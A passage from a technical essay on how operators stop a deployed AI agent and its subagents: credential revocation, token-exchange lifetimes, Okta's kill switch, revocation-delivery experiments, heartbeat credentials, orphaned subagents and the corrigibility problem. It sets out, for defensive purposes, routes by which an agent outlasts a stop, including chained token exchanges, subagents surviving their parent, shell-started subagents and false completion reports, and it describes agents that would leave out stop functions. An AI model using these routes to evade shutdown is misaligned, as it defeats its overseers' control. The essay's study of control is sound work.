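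A fixed key for the purpose of the order, such as "gloves, week 49", would catch a reworded request to the same supplier but not the order placed with the competitor, which has no record of the key. Zhou and Zhang suggest limiting the total quantity instead. Before any purchase, the system checks the remaining allowance and reserves part of it in a single indivisible step, so two agents cannot both take the last item. With a limit of 40 boxes, the original order reserves the whole allowance. Because that order's outcome is unknown, the reservation stays in place, and the system refuses both replacement orders whatever their wording.

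This still requires software that can detect when two requests are for the same thing. Counting boxes of gloves is easy if every order passes through one purchasing system, but it is harder to detect that an email asking a supplier for a favour is a second attempt at a failed order.

### The reorder at 02:00

Suppose that at 02:00 a scheduler will put a reorder message on a queue, and a worker will then send the supplier a fixed order for 40 boxes. At 14:00 the day before, the reorder is still only an entry in the scheduler, and the operator has twelve hours to prevent the order by deleting that entry. If the entry repeats every night, the operator has to delete the whole series, not just the next run.

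If the operator kills only the agent, the order goes out on time, since neither the scheduler nor the worker needs the model. If the operator also shuts down the workers, the message waits in the queue, and the order goes out when somebody restarts the workers in the morning. If the workers are running but their login to the supplier no longer works, the message fails five times within about two and a half minutes and moves to the dead-letter queue. An engineer who finds it there with an error about an expired login might reasonably renew the login and requeue the message.

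Once the worker has sent the order, the operator depends on the supplier to cancel it. If the supplier's system accepted the order as a task, the operator can request cancellation and check the status until the task reaches a final state. If the request timed out, the company should treat the 40 boxes as bought until the supplier's records show otherwise, and tell the stockroom manager, who may be about to order gloves by phone.

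## Revoking credentials the agent holds or has passed on

Finding every queued and scheduled task takes time, so an operator may prefer to withdraw the agent's permissions and let the services refuse any requests that arrive. How soon they start refusing depends on which credentials the agent holds, who else has copies or replacements, and how each service checks credentials.

### Tokens, keys and exchanges

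Many agents get their permissions through OAuth, a standard in which an authorization server (the issuer) gives a program tokens to use instead of the user's password. The agent sends an *access token* with each request, and the token typically expires within an hour. A *refresh token* lasts longer. The agent sends it only to the issuer, which returns a new access token. An agent with a refresh token can therefore work for days by replacing each access token as it expires.

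*Token exchange* lets a program use one token to obtain another. *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, gives the example of a web service that exchanges a caller's token for a second one, valid for a minute, to use with a backend system. An agent's payment tool might do the same to get a token that the payment provider accepts. The original token normally stays valid, so the operator has two tokens to revoke and may know about only one.

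An *API key* is a fixed secret that a service gives to a customer. It often has no expiry date, and several programs may share it. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) calls such broad, easily copied secrets the worst kind of credential for an agent. South describes more modern systems that still use them, in which a gateway accepts an agent's own token and swaps it for the API key that an older service expects. The older service receives the same key whichever agent made the request, so it cannot refuse one agent and serve the rest. If the company replaces the key, every program that still uses the old one stops working.

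### How a service checks a token

A *self-contained* access token carries its own permissions, an expiry date and the issuer's signature, so the service can verify it without contacting anyone. Other access tokens are only reference numbers, and the service has to look up what each one permits by querying the issuer. *OAuth Introspection* (Richer, 2015) standardizes this query, and the response includes whether the token is still active.

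The self-contained design is faster and keeps working when the issuer is down, but it makes revocation hard. *Provable Authority* (2026) explains that a signature and an expiry date show that a credential came from the issuer, is unaltered and has not expired, but not whether it has since been revoked.

The standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Revocation* (Lodderstedt, Dronia and Scurtescu, 2013) requires issuers to let programs revoke refresh tokens, but does not require them to support revoking access tokens. If an operator revokes only the access token, the issuer may leave the refresh token working, and the agent can use it to get another access token, so the operator should revoke the refresh token. An issuer that supports revoking both kinds of token should then also invalidate the access tokens that came from the same grant.

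The issuer accepts a revocation request only from the program that received the token. An operator who has killed the runtime therefore needs the agent's own login and the token's text, which may be in a vault. The issuer returns the same success code whether it revoked the token or did not recognise the string, because an invalid token is already useless. If the operator pastes the token with a character missing, the issuer reports success and the real token still works.

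*Global Token Revocation* (Parecki, 2026), a draft standard, would let a security tool have all of a user's tokens revoked without searching for each one. The tool would ask the issuer to revoke them and to require a new login before issuing more. Having to log in again delays a person whose account was hijacked, but it may not delay an agent that stores its own password and can log in within a second.

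### How long a revoked agent can keep acting

Suppose every service checks only the signature and the expiry date. After the operator revokes the agent's access, some of the issuer's servers may not have heard yet and may still hand out tokens. Call the time until the last of them hears *p*, the propagation delay. From then on no new tokens appear, and the agent has only what is already in circulation. Let *R* be the longest remaining lifetime among those tokens. A service with a slow clock, or one that deliberately allows some leeway, accepts a token for a further time *c* after it expires. The agent can therefore keep acting for a time *T*, where

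*T ≤ R + p + c*

If the issuer hands out a token just before it stops issuing them, the token has its whole lifetime *L* left, so *R* can be as large as *L*. If tokens last 60 minutes and the propagation delay and clock tolerance are one minute each, the agent may keep its access for 62 minutes.

If the services check every request with the issuer, *R* drops out of the formula, leaving the propagation delay plus however long a service reuses an earlier answer.

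Token exchange can make the bound much larger. Suppose the purchasing agent received a 60-minute token at 14:00, just before the operator pressed stop, and passed it to a payment tool. Just before 15:00 the tool exchanges it for a new token, which also lasts 60 minutes. Just before 16:00 it does so again. After *k* exchanges, the last token expires almost (*k* + 1)*L* after the stop. Leaving out the propagation delay and clock tolerance, the limits are:

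| Exchanges after the stop | Last token expires, no cap | Last token expires, capped by its parent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15:00 | 15:00 |
| 1 | 16:00 | 15:00 |
| 2 | 17:00 | 15:00 |
| 3 | 18:00 | 15:00 |

The middle column assumes that whoever performs the exchange does not learn of the revocation, which is quite possible when the exchange happens at another company. Jones and colleagues write that an exchange creates no tight link between the old token and the new one, so whether a revocation carries over to the new token depends on the deployment. They also allow an exchange to return a refresh token for work that has to continue after the original credential is no longer valid, in which case even the middle column is too optimistic.

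Under the cap in the last column, a new token expires after its normal lifetime or when its parent does, whichever comes first. No token in the chain can then outlast the first one, however many exchanges take place. *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, enforces this with cryptography, so a delegated token with a later expiry than its parent's fails verification. It also limits chains to three delegations by default. Yakung (2026) proposes a similar cap in *Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)*. The cap requires more renewals, because extending a parent token's expiry doesn't extend the tokens already made from it. A subagent on a long task therefore needs a new token each time the parent's expiry is extended.

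The bound does not cover stored jobs that never present the token again, so Zhu and Wang count a revocation receipt only as proof that one carrier is closed. They list every other carrier descended from it as open or unknown until separate evidence shows otherwise.

A fast agent can also do a lot within a time limit of minutes, so South recommends credentials that permit a fixed number of operations. A token valid for five payments limits the damage to those five, even if the revocation never arrives. The services that accept the token need a shared counter, though, because two services that each check it offline could each allow five payments.

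### Okta's kill switch

Okta sells software that companies use to manage logins, and some of it now covers AI agents. In a product announcement, Okta promises that a company can "instantly revoke all access tokens" if an agent strays from its task, and calls this a "kill switch".

Okta's support page on the kill switch describes a manual procedure. An administrator has to disable the agent's record, the application linked to it and the authorization server that issues its tokens. The agent then cannot get new tokens, but those it already has remain valid until they expire, unless the administrator also revokes them.

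The three steps stop new tokens but do not change *R* in the formula. An agent that received a 60-minute token at 13:59 could still use it at 14:58. Explicit revocation can shorten this period, but only at services that check tokens with the issuer or are notified of the revocation some other way. If the administrator revokes the tokens before disabling the agent, the agent can fetch a new one in between. Disabling the authorization server may also stop other programs from getting tokens from it, which is a reason to give important agents their own server.

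According to the same page, nothing triggers the procedure automatically, neither a policy violation nor odd behaviour. Okta advises customers who need a faster response to set up monitoring alerts and keep written instructions for staff. It plans automatic triggers but had not released any when it wrote the page. The time someone takes to notice the alert and work through the steps must be added to *T*.

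Okta also offers a gateway that sits between agents and their tools. Anthony (2026), in *Agent gateway lets Okta police AI agent runtime actions*, reports that it monitors agents and decides what they are authorized to do while they run. Okta says in its announcement that the gateway keeps credentials for outside services away from the agent and obtains a short-lived one when the agent calls a tool. An administrator can cut off an agent at the gateway, which blocks new connections.

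Zhou and Zhang describe research designs that also leave credentials with an intermediary. In one, the intermediary carries out the approved operation itself, so the agent never has a token to copy or pass on. This makes stopping the agent much faster, because the intermediary can refuse the next request even if the token it holds is valid for another week. The design works only if the agent has no other route to the service, and a large company will probably have to notify more than one intermediary.

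### When a revocation is complete

Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, studied what happens when a company has many gateways. Each gateway in their setup keeps its own copy of the agent's permissions, so a revocation has to reach all of them. They divide its journey into six stages:

- **C0:** the issuer records the revocation.
- **C1:** the sending system puts a signed notice in a durable queue.
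- **C2:** the receiving system acknowledges the notice.
- **C3:** the receiving system verifies the notice and stores it durably.
- **C4:** every gateway that might accept the agent's permission has switched to refusing it and has returned a receipt.
- **C5:** no effect that the revocation should prevent takes place through any of those gateways during a stated period.

A revocation is complete when C0, C4 and C5 all hold. The stages in between show progress, but they are not part of the test.

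C5 is needed even when a gateway refuses the agent's new calls, because a call that has already passed its check can still take effect, like the write in Santos-Grueiro's Kafka experiment. Establishing C5 requires inspecting the files or the database, since the gateway's log records only which calls it allowed or refused.

Liu and colleagues also prove that no evidence ending at C3 can establish completion. Two runs can have identical records up to that point but end differently. In one, every gateway receives the notice and refuses the agent. In the other, the notice doesn't reach one gateway, which lets a call through. A program with access only to C0 through C3 must report the same result for both runs. If it reports "complete", it is wrong about the second run, but if it reports "not complete", it can never confirm a successful revocation.

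There are two ways to avoid the proof's conclusion. The system could guarantee that notices always arrive within a known time, or the gateways could refuse any agent they have not heard about recently.

### The 16-host experiment

To show the gap in a running system, Liu and colleagues rented 16 machines in one Amazon cloud region. Eight were gateways, and another ran Keycloak, an open-source identity server. Keycloak sent each revocation to two receivers, A and B, and each receiver had to pass it on to four gateways. The gateways were in front of a file service and a database.

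The workload was a fixed set of 225 calls. Each would create one file or one database row, so the researchers could count the new files and rows at the two services instead of relying on the gateways' reports. A's gateways handled 113 of the calls and B's handled 112.

Each round had three phases. In the first, everything worked. In the second, a network rule stopped B from reaching its gateways but did not affect any other traffic. In the third, the researchers removed the rule. In every phase, they revoked a real Keycloak session and then sent all 225 calls. Half the rounds ran the first two phases in the opposite order.

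When everything worked, the gateways refused every call. With the rule in place, B still acknowledged and stored the revocation, so the records showed C2 and C3 as normal. But B's four gateways did not receive the notice and allowed all 112 of their calls, all of which took effect. Once the rule was gone, the gateways received the notice and refused every call again. The result was the same in all 30 rounds and in 30 more on a second set of machines.

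The 49.78% figure is B's share of the calls, which the researchers fixed beforehand, so it doesn't measure how often such faults happen in real companies. The test does show how serious a fault can be while every delivery record looks healthy. In a second test, run on a single machine with different permission-checking software, 112 of 225 calls also took effect.

A related test shows why resending a notice may not help. When a receiver polled Keycloak for its notices, its gateway kept allowing calls until the receiver polled, then refused all calls. But Keycloak marks a notice as delivered once the receiver acknowledges it. If the receiver then fails to pass the notice on to the gateway, polling again won't return it, so repairs have to start from the missing gateway receipts.

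### The same fault with a live agent

Liu and colleagues also ran an existing benchmark agent on GPT-4.1 mini, an older OpenAI model, because fixed calls cannot show how an agent reacts to a refusal. The agent worked on ten file and database tasks, twice under each condition. They revoked its access after its first tool call finished but before it received the result, then waited until both receivers had verified the notice.

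| | Notice reaches the gateways | Notice stored but not passed on |
|---|---|---|
| Runs | 20 | 20 |
| Runs with later calls | 17 | 18 |
| Later calls | 31, all refused | 344, all allowed |
| Effects | 0 | 145 |

The agent chose its next step after seeing each result, so the two call totals don't measure how well revocation works. It usually gave up within a call or two of a refusal, and it carried on when its calls succeeded. The 145 effects came from 16 of the 20 runs. In two others the agent made no further calls, and in the last two its calls changed nothing. A missed notice therefore lets an agent act, but the agent may not do so. The agent also performed poorly on its tasks, and only 4 of 60 task runs, including those without any revocation, passed the benchmark's own check.

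### Negative results and limits

Liu and colleagues report two ideas that failed. One was a repair scheme that let gateways get missed notices from other gateways or from a readable log. In a simulation of 1,000 gateways with 20% of deliveries blocked, each gateway wrongly allowed 0.877 calls on average under this scheme, against 50.549 when gateways relied on checking a log at intervals. With 50% blocked, the repair scheme still wrongly allowed only 1.663 calls per gateway, but it needed 9.501 messages per gateway. The researchers counted this as a failure because it exceeded the maximum of 8.1 they had set in advance. Checking the log at intervals took 6.001 messages, which was within the limit.

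The other idea was to protect the riskiest permissions first. The researchers wanted this to reduce harm by 30% on tasks from the external benchmark. They found no improvement, and the estimates suggested slightly more harm.

They also built a monitor that applies the full C0–C5 test. It needs a fixed list of gateways, expected calls and a closing time, and it reports a revocation as complete, partial, uncertain or violated. If an effect has got through, a late receipt cannot reverse the verdict. The monitor was tested on eight scenarios, and revocation was complete in only one. A rule that accepted C3 wrongly passed seven scenarios, and a rule that accepted C4 wrongly passed five. The monitor made no mistakes, but the researchers had built it with these scenarios in mind.

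The monitor cannot detect effects through a gateway that is missing from its list. It also relies on the issuer's and sender's evidence without verifying it. The 16-host experiment tested one type of fault. It used the researchers' own receivers and gateways, and the Keycloak feature that sends the notices was experimental. These limitations don't weaken the proof, which requires only one gateway that can miss a notice.

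Operators should ask the gateways for receipts. Liu and colleagues suggest that, while some receipts are missing, operators pause new tool calls in high-impact work, send them through a live check or end the affected tasks.

### Credentials that need a heartbeat

The second option the proof leaves open is to treat the absence of a recent message as a refusal. In *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials* (Deochake, 2026), a parent agent signs a short message, called a heartbeat, every 10 seconds, and its subagents attach the latest one to each request. The service checks the signature against a stored public key and refuses the request if the heartbeat is more than three intervals old by the service's own clock. The operator can therefore stop every subagent by stopping the parent from signing, without having to deliver a revocation notice.

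The longest delay is the 30 seconds for which a service accepts an old heartbeat, plus one 10-second interval, plus any clock error. Without clock error, the limit is 40 seconds, and Deochake measured 39.2. If a service's clock is 30 seconds behind, the limit rises to 70 seconds.

Deochake then tried the idea with five subagents running on GPT-4o mini. After the parent died, subagents with ordinary one-hour tokens made 175 more tool calls in the 45 seconds observed and could have continued for most of an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in about 12 seconds and none after that. When instructed to ignore authentication errors, the model kept trying, but every attempt failed.

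Deochake describes the improvement over OAuth as 90-fold, based on comparing 40 seconds with a one-hour token lifetime. Compared with five-minute tokens, the improvement would be about sevenfold. Services that check every request with the issuer could revoke access faster than heartbeats do, provided the issuer is reachable.

| Method | Longest delay before refusal | If messages stop arriving | Load |
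|---|---|---|---|
| Five-minute token, checked offline | 5 minutes plus *p* and *c* | healthy agents stop when their tokens expire | one renewal per agent every 5 minutes |
| Heartbeat every 10 seconds | 40 seconds plus clock error | healthy agents stop after 40 seconds | one small message per subagent every 10 seconds |
| Asking the issuer about every request | *p* plus any reuse of old answers | the service must refuse everyone or admit everyone | one query per request |
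| Revocation notice sent to each service | delivery time, or until expiry if the notice is lost | healthy agents continue, and so may the revoked one | one notice per service, plus repairs |

Faster revocation reduces availability. With heartbeats, a 40-second network fault freezes a healthy group of agents, and Deochake accepts that this would be too fragile for critical work. Occasional lost heartbeats matter much less. In a simulation that lost 10% of heartbeats, services wrongly refused 0.15% of legitimate requests, and handing out several heartbeats in advance cut this to 0.01%. But subagents can also use the spare heartbeats after a stop, until the heartbeats go stale or somebody tells the services to reject the parent's key. Telling the services requires the message that the design was supposed to avoid.

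Deochake writes that checks with the issuer fail open, meaning that the service admits everyone when it cannot reach the issuer. A service could instead refuse everyone, and Liu and colleagues simulated both versions. Refusing everyone lost 20% of legitimate access when 20% of messages failed. Both versions needed 600 messages per gateway, compared with 12 for heartbeats and about 8 for notices with repair. The heartbeat design still failed their overall test because it used too many messages and left no record of the revocation. A service that stops receiving heartbeats cannot tell whether someone stopped them deliberately or the connection failed.

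Heartbeats have other weak points. If the runtime restarts a dead parent automatically and the new process can use the same signing key, the heartbeats resume, so the operator has to disable the signing itself. A parent can try to cut off one subagent by not sending it heartbeats, but the same heartbeat works for all of its subagents, so another could pass one on. Every service also has to add the heartbeat check. A company can do this for its own systems, but a glove supplier is unlikely to do it for one customer.

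### Removing the agent's identity

All of these methods deal with credentials that services have already issued. The agent's identity, the registered account that lets it log in and request more credentials, is separate. South warns that if a company only revokes an agent's access, the agent may keep its registration and its trusted status with other systems. Someone could later reactivate it.

Removing the agent's identity resembles deleting a departing employee's accounts. Many companies use a standard called SCIM to create and delete staff accounts across all their software, and engineers are working on an experimental extension for agents. In the full procedure South describes, the company deletes the agent at its central identity provider. The provider then invalidates the credentials it issued and notifies every connected service. Each service removes the agent from its access lists,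 and somebody takes over or shuts down whatever the agent owned.

Deleting the agent's identity is a poor first step in an emergency, because the identity's record may be the best guide to which services the agent could use. If the operator has a separate login for cancelling remote tasks, it seems safer to disable the account at once, revoke the tokens, and delete the identity after dealing with those tasks.

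Revoking tokens does not stop the 02:00 reorder if the worker that places it logs in with the agent's account and gets a new token each time. If the operator revokes every token at 14:00 but leaves the account active, the worker gets a new token at 02:00 and orders the gloves. Disabling the account prevents this. If the worker uses the company's shared API key instead, the order goes out even after every system has deleted the agent, because the supplier has no record of the agent.

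## Finding and stopping subagents

At 14:00 the purchasing agent has two subagents. If a subagent has its own login, disabling the purchasing agent's account does not affect the subagent, so the operator has to find and stop it separately. That is hard if the only list of subagents was in the memory of the process the operator has just killed.

### How subagents start

The simplest subagent is a second loop inside its parent's process, and it ends when that process ends. Others run separately. *Quine* (2026) describes a runtime in which every agent is an ordinary operating-system process. A parent can wait for a child to finish or leave it running in the background. Each child inherits the parent's environment variables, where many programs keep their API keys. An agent can also hand a task to an agent at another company, which may start subagents that the first company never learns about.

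An orphaned subagent can be as dangerous as its parent. In *Ring-0 by Default*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI under three permission settings each. In all 45 runs, the subagent had the same ability as its parent to write outside the project folder.

### Who keeps the list

A runtime needs a subagent's ID to collect its result, and the easiest place to keep the ID is the parent agent's memory. If the operator kills the parent before its subagents, those IDs are lost, and any subagents running in separate processes can continue as orphans. Linux and similar systems then give each orphaned process a new parent, usually *init*, the first process the machine started, so the machine's process list no longer shows which agent started the orphan.

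A background task can also keep running after someone uses the runtime's own stop function. Li and colleagues tested how the three coding agents stop a background task, with five runs for each. Claude Code reported success and deleted the task from its records, but the process kept running with init as its new parent. Codex CLI sent Ctrl-C to the task's terminal session, which stopped the right process. Gemini CLI could list background processes but had no function for stopping them, and its IDs referred to a wrapper program around each task.

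Killing a parent can also remove the only agent allowed to stop its children. *When Child Inherits* (2026) sets out a default policy that lets the root agent terminate any agent, while other agents may terminate only their direct children. If the middle agent in a chain of three dies, only the root can still stop the last one. If the root is dead too, the operator has to stop the last agent from outside.

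Keeping a record of subagents outside the parent avoids some of these problems. In *Prime Agent* (2026), a background program holds the root's and subagents' sessions and stores a permanent parent ID for each, so the tree survives when a session unloads. But closing the user's window leaves every session running, and an unloaded subagent can later resume with its messages still queued. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), a finished subagent sleeps with its context intact, and any incoming message can wake it.

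If the operator copies the list of subagents and then kills the parent, the parent can start another subagent in between that isn't on the list. It seems safer to block new subagents first, then copy the list, stop the subagents and kill the parent last.

### Counting messages to detect the end

A root agent can detect that all the work below it has finished without having a list of subagents. *Termination detection for diffusing computations* (Dijkstra and Scholten, 1979) gives a method for any computation that starts at one machine and spreads as machines pass subtasks to one another. The receiver of each message that passes on work must eventually send one signal back. Each machine, or here each agent, keeps one count of the signals it *owes* for messages it has received and another of the signals it *awaits* for messages it has sent.

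1. When an agent sends a message, its own "awaits" count and the receiver's "owes" count each rise by one. A returned signal lowers both.
2. If an agent with both counts at zero receives a message, it records the sender as its parent.
3. The agent can return its other signals at any time but must keep one for its parent until last.
4. It returns that last signal only when it has no more messages to send and awaits nothing.
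5. When the root awaits nothing, the whole computation has finished.

Suppose a root agent starts subagents A and B, and A starts C. B also sends C a message with a delivery date. Each cell below gives the signals an agent owes, then the signals it awaits.

| Event | Root | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root sends tasks to A and B | 0, 2 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A starts C with a task | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
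| B sends C the delivery date | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 2, 0 |
| C signals B | 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| B finishes and signals the root | 0, 1 | 1, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| C finishes and signals A | 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| A signals the root | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

A may have finished its own work long before the last row, but it cannot signal the root while it is still waiting for C's signal. Any busy agent has a chain of parents leading up to the root, and every agent on that chain is waiting for at least one signal, so the root's count cannot reach zero while any agent is busy. Dijkstra and Scholten also prove that once the work has ended, the remaining signals bring the root's count to zero in a finite number of steps.

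The root never learns that C exists. According to the paper, an agent doesn't need to record where it sent its messages, because a single number is enough. This reduces record-keeping but doesn't help much in stopping anything. If the root's count stays at one, the operator knows that something is still running, but not what it is or where.

### Where agents break the assumptions

The proof assumes that every message that passes on work is counted. If A starts C through a shell command instead of the runtime's own function, that message goes uncounted, and A can signal the root while C is still working. The algorithm also defines "finished" only in terms of messages between agents, so a subagent with a payment still processing could count as finished. To prevent this, the subagent would have to wait for all its tool calls to return before sending its last signal.

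Crashes usually cause the opposite error. If C dies before signalling A, A and the root wait forever. This is the safer error, but a developer may try to fix it by having the runtime send the missing signals for any agent that crashes. With that fix, if A crashes while C is still working, the runtime signals the root on A's behalf and the root's count reaches zero too early. If the operator has killed the root, no agent is left to receive the final signal.

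Timers break the rule that an agent with both counts at zero sends nothing until a message arrives. Suppose a subagent schedules the 02:00 reorder, finishes its other work and returns its last signal at 13:50. The root's count reaches zero, and twelve hours later the timer starts the work again. The subagent could keep its last signal until the timer fires or someone deletes it. But if the reorder repeats every night, the work never ends and the subagent never returns the signal. The proof doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that each agent sends only a finite number of messages.

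An agent that is still part of the computation can wake a finished subagent without breaking the algorithm. The subagent gets a new parent and must send a signal again. A message from outside the computation is a problem because the proof allows only one starting point. In *Prime Agent*, a person can open any subagent's session and type a new instruction. Another team's agent can also send work to a shared subagent. Each source would need its own set of counts.

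Zhu and Wang also use the idea that work can still be in transit between two idle programs, but they count permissions and their possible effects instead of busy processes.

### Older remedies for orphans

Engineers encountered this problem in *remote procedure calls*, which let a program run a function on another machine almost as if it were local. If the calling machine crashes, the function can keep running as an *orphan*, with no program waiting for its result. By the early 1980s, researchers had worked out several ways to deal with orphans.

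In *extermination*, a machine that restarts after a crash reads a list of its unfinished calls, known as orphans, and asks the machines running them to kill them. Those machines do the same for any further calls the orphans made. Extermination stops only orphans. The list has to be on storage that survives the crash, and every machine in the chain has to be reachable, so orphans on machines that are down are missed.

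*Expiration* gives each call a fixed end time that also applies to any calls it makes. Each machine regularly checks its own work and kills whatever has expired, so nobody has to find the orphans. But the machines' clocks have to be synchronized, and a short limit can also kill legitimate work. One variation lets work continue past its limit if its parent allows it, which requires checking with each parent in turn up to the root. Deochake's heartbeat credentials resemble this, since subagents can use a service only while their parent keeps sending new heartbeats.

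Some agent runtimes use a weaker form of expiration. By default, *EffGen* (2026) allows three levels of subagents and gives each subagent half its parent's time limit. If the root agent has 60 minutes, the levels below it can have 30, 15 and 7.5 minutes. If each clock starts when the subagent starts, and subagents can outlive their parents, a chain could last almost 112.5 minutes, with each agent starting the next just before its own time runs out. One fixed end time would stop the whole chain at 60 minutes, much as a chain of token exchanges is limited when no token can expire later than its parent.

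*Reincarnation* is for cases where extermination has failed. A machine announces a new epoch, a numbered period, across the network. Every machine that receives the announcement kills all work it is doing for other machines, whether orphaned or not. A gentler version first tries to contact the parent of each piece of work, and kills the work only if the parent doesn't respond. This spares healthy work, but every machine in the network has to make the checks.

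These remedies let subagents keep working if their parent is still running. That suits recovery from a crash, but an operator who is stopping an agent may want to end its subagents while the agent is still running. An automatic restart could also bring the parent back, and the parent would then confirm that its old subagents should continue.

### A subagent that two teams use

The purchasing agent, A, and another team's repairs agent, B, share one of A's subagents, C, which places orders. The company authorises A and B directly. Both delegate to C, and C delegates to D, a delivery subagent that runs at a courier company.

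At 14:00 the operator withdraws A's delegation to C. A *tree cascade* stops C and everything below it. This would be right in a tree, where every subagent has one parent, but here it cuts off C and D while the repairs team still needs them. C and D should both keep their authority, because the company still authorises them through B.

Now suppose the repairs team had withdrawn its delegation at noon. A's delegation was then the only source of authority for C and D, so both should stop. If the company stops only the agents it owns, it stops C but leaves D running.

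| Method | Stops if B still authorises C | Stops if B withdrew at noon |
|---|---|---|
| Tree cascade | C and D | C and D |
| Only agents the company owns | C | C |
| Edge-based rule | nobody | C and D |

The rule in the last row comes from Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026), in *VERA*. They treat each delegation as an edge in a graph and define the agents that should lose authority as

*T = reach(G) − reach(G without e)*

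Here *G* is the graph, *e* is the withdrawn delegation, and *reach* is the set of agents connected to a trusted starting point by an unbroken chain of delegations. The system finds this set before and after removing *e*, and agents that are only in the first set lose their authority.

When teams withdraw several delegations at once, the software must remove all the withdrawn edges from the graph before looking for paths. Suppose both teams press stop at 14:00. If the software checks each withdrawal separately against the original graph, it finds that C still has a path through B in one case and through A in the other, so it stops no agents. If it removes both edges first, it finds that C and D should stop. This is quite likely to matter in an emergency, when teams are withdrawing many permissions together.

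The parent's owner signs each delegation, and the subagent's owner signs a complete list of the delegations the subagent has accepted, so that a service can check the result. A dishonest report therefore can't make C look cut off by leaving out B. For a graph of 2,000 agents, finding the set took about 2 milliseconds and checking the signatures took just under half a second.

### How VERA performed

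Liu and colleagues ran 25 combinations of workflow and input in LangGraph, 20 times each. In 13 of the 25, some agent had more than one parent, and in 8, agents with different owners shared a subagent. The repeats were deterministic, so they tested the software's stability but added no evidence about how common sharing is.

The researchers then replayed 1,960 withdrawals of a single delegation. The tree cascade stopped exactly the right agents in 35.7% of them. The method limited to one owner did so in 49.0%, but it missed agents in all 880 cases where someone else's agent should have lost authority. In 320 withdrawals, the subagent had another parent that still authorised it. The tree cascade stopped the subagent in all 320, while the edge-based rule kept it running.

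The edge-based rule was right in all 1,960 cases by definition, because the researchers used it to decide the correct answers. The useful results are the error rates of the other methods, which depend on the workflows the researchers chose. As a check on real software, they extracted 47 workflow graphs from 28 open-source LangGraph applications. In 31 of the graphs, at least one agent had several parents. The graphs show how control can pass through the code, but not which agents delegated authority while it ran.

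In tests on random graphs, handling simultaneous withdrawals separately missed at least one agent in about 21% of the sampled sets. The checker rejected all 500 revocations from unauthorised signers and all 260 reports that left out a delegation.

VERA determines which agents should lose authority but does not send the revocation notices, so an agent can keep acting if a notice is missed. It also cannot account for unrecorded delegations.

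### Work that needs more than one permission

VERA would leave C running because the repairs team still authorises it, but that doesn't determine what happens to the glove order C is halfway through placing for the purchasing agent. Zhu and Wang decide what happens to each piece of work separately.

The system records every set of permissions that would be just enough to authorise the work, and which set the work is using. Checking a supplier's prices might need permission from either A or B, which gives two sets, {A} and {B}. An order that charges half its cost to each team's budget needs both permissions, so it has one set, {A, B}.

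If the price check is running under {A} when the operator retires A's permission, it needs a fresh decision before it can continue under {B}, like the shared worker in their counterexample. If B's permission is current, the system switches the work to {B} in one indivisible step, keeping the task the same and allowing no wider effects. Every set for the shared order includes A, so C cannot continue the order even though B still authorises C. VERA's rule would wrongly let the order continue, because it requires only one surviving path. Liu and colleagues say that work needing several approvals requires a different rule.

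Two of the cases in Zhu and Wang's scripted test suite covered this distinction. In one, B's permission had moved to a second version before the switch, and the work could continue only under that version. In the other, the system refused work that needed both permissions but came with only B's.

### Keeping new subsystems stoppable

An operator would have less searching to do if agents created only subagents that the operator could stop. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) makes this a requirement for advanced AI. The paper defines a *corrigible* agent as one that cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down, and that preserves their ability to do so as it creates new subsystems or modifies itself. Any agents it creates must therefore be corrigible too.

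They studied agents that choose whichever action has the highest expected *utility*, a number that scores outcomes. Such an agent needs one score for its normal goal, *U_N*, and another for shutting down properly, *U_S*. If shutdown scores too low, the agent has a reason to prevent anyone from pressing the button. If it scores too high, the agent has a reason to get the button pressed. A technique called *utility indifference* adds a correction *f* to *U_S* so that the agent expects the same total either way:

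*f = E[U_N if nobody presses] − E[U_S if someone presses]*

*E* means the expected value, and *f* depends on what the agent does before anyone presses the button.

The correction removes the agent's reason to keep its subsystems stoppable. In one of their examples, an agent on a building site writes the control software for heavy machinery. Suppose that adding a stop function costs one point of its normal goal, and that leaving it out costs 1,000 points if someone later presses the button:

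| | With a stop function | Without one |
|---|---|---|
| *U_N* if nobody presses | 99 | 100 |
| *U_S* if someone presses | 0 | −1,000 |
| Correction *f* | 99 | 1,100 |
| Total if someone presses | 99 | 100 |

The correction offsets the whole penalty, so the agent leaves out the stop function. Soares and colleagues prove that this happens however little the agent loses by including the stop function and however large the penalty for leaving it out. They also mention Stuart Armstrong's version of the technique, which avoids this failure but can make the agent take bad gambles.

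Some researchers doubt that a penalty for unstoppable subsystems would be enough, since a capable agent would have a reason to look for ways around it. They also argue that the agent should not preserve its ability to shut down "at all costs", because it might then spend enormous resources repeatedly checking that it still could. They left the problem open. Researchers have since proposed goals that extend to any agents the first one creates, and have trained simple agents with such goals in small simulated worlds.

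A language model has no explicit utility function, so the theorem doesn't apply directly to the purchasing agent. Its runtime can enforce part of the requirement whatever the model's goals are. Before starting a subagent, the runtime can record it outside the parent's process, set a fixed end time and make sure the operator can stop it. This fails if the agent can start programs through a shell the runtime doesn't control.

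### Whose cooperation a stop needs

| Method | What the subagent must do | What others must do |
|---|---|---|
| Cancellation request | check for it and stop | deliver it |
| Dijkstra–Scholten | count messages and signal honestly | keep the root alive |
| Extermination | nothing, if the host kills it | keep a list and reach every host |
| Expiration | nothing, if the host enforces it | check the time and kill expired work |
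| Killing the container | nothing | keep the subagent inside it |
| Fences and edge-based revocation | nothing | have every service check permissions |
| Corrigible goals | want to remain stoppable | train it successfully |

Methods that rely on the subagent are weakest when the operator is stopping it for bad behaviour. A subagent can report that it has finished when it has not, and the parent may not know who wrote the report. Li and colleagues found that Codex CLI relays reports in a form that lets one sender impersonate another, while Claude Code and Gemini CLI prevent this.

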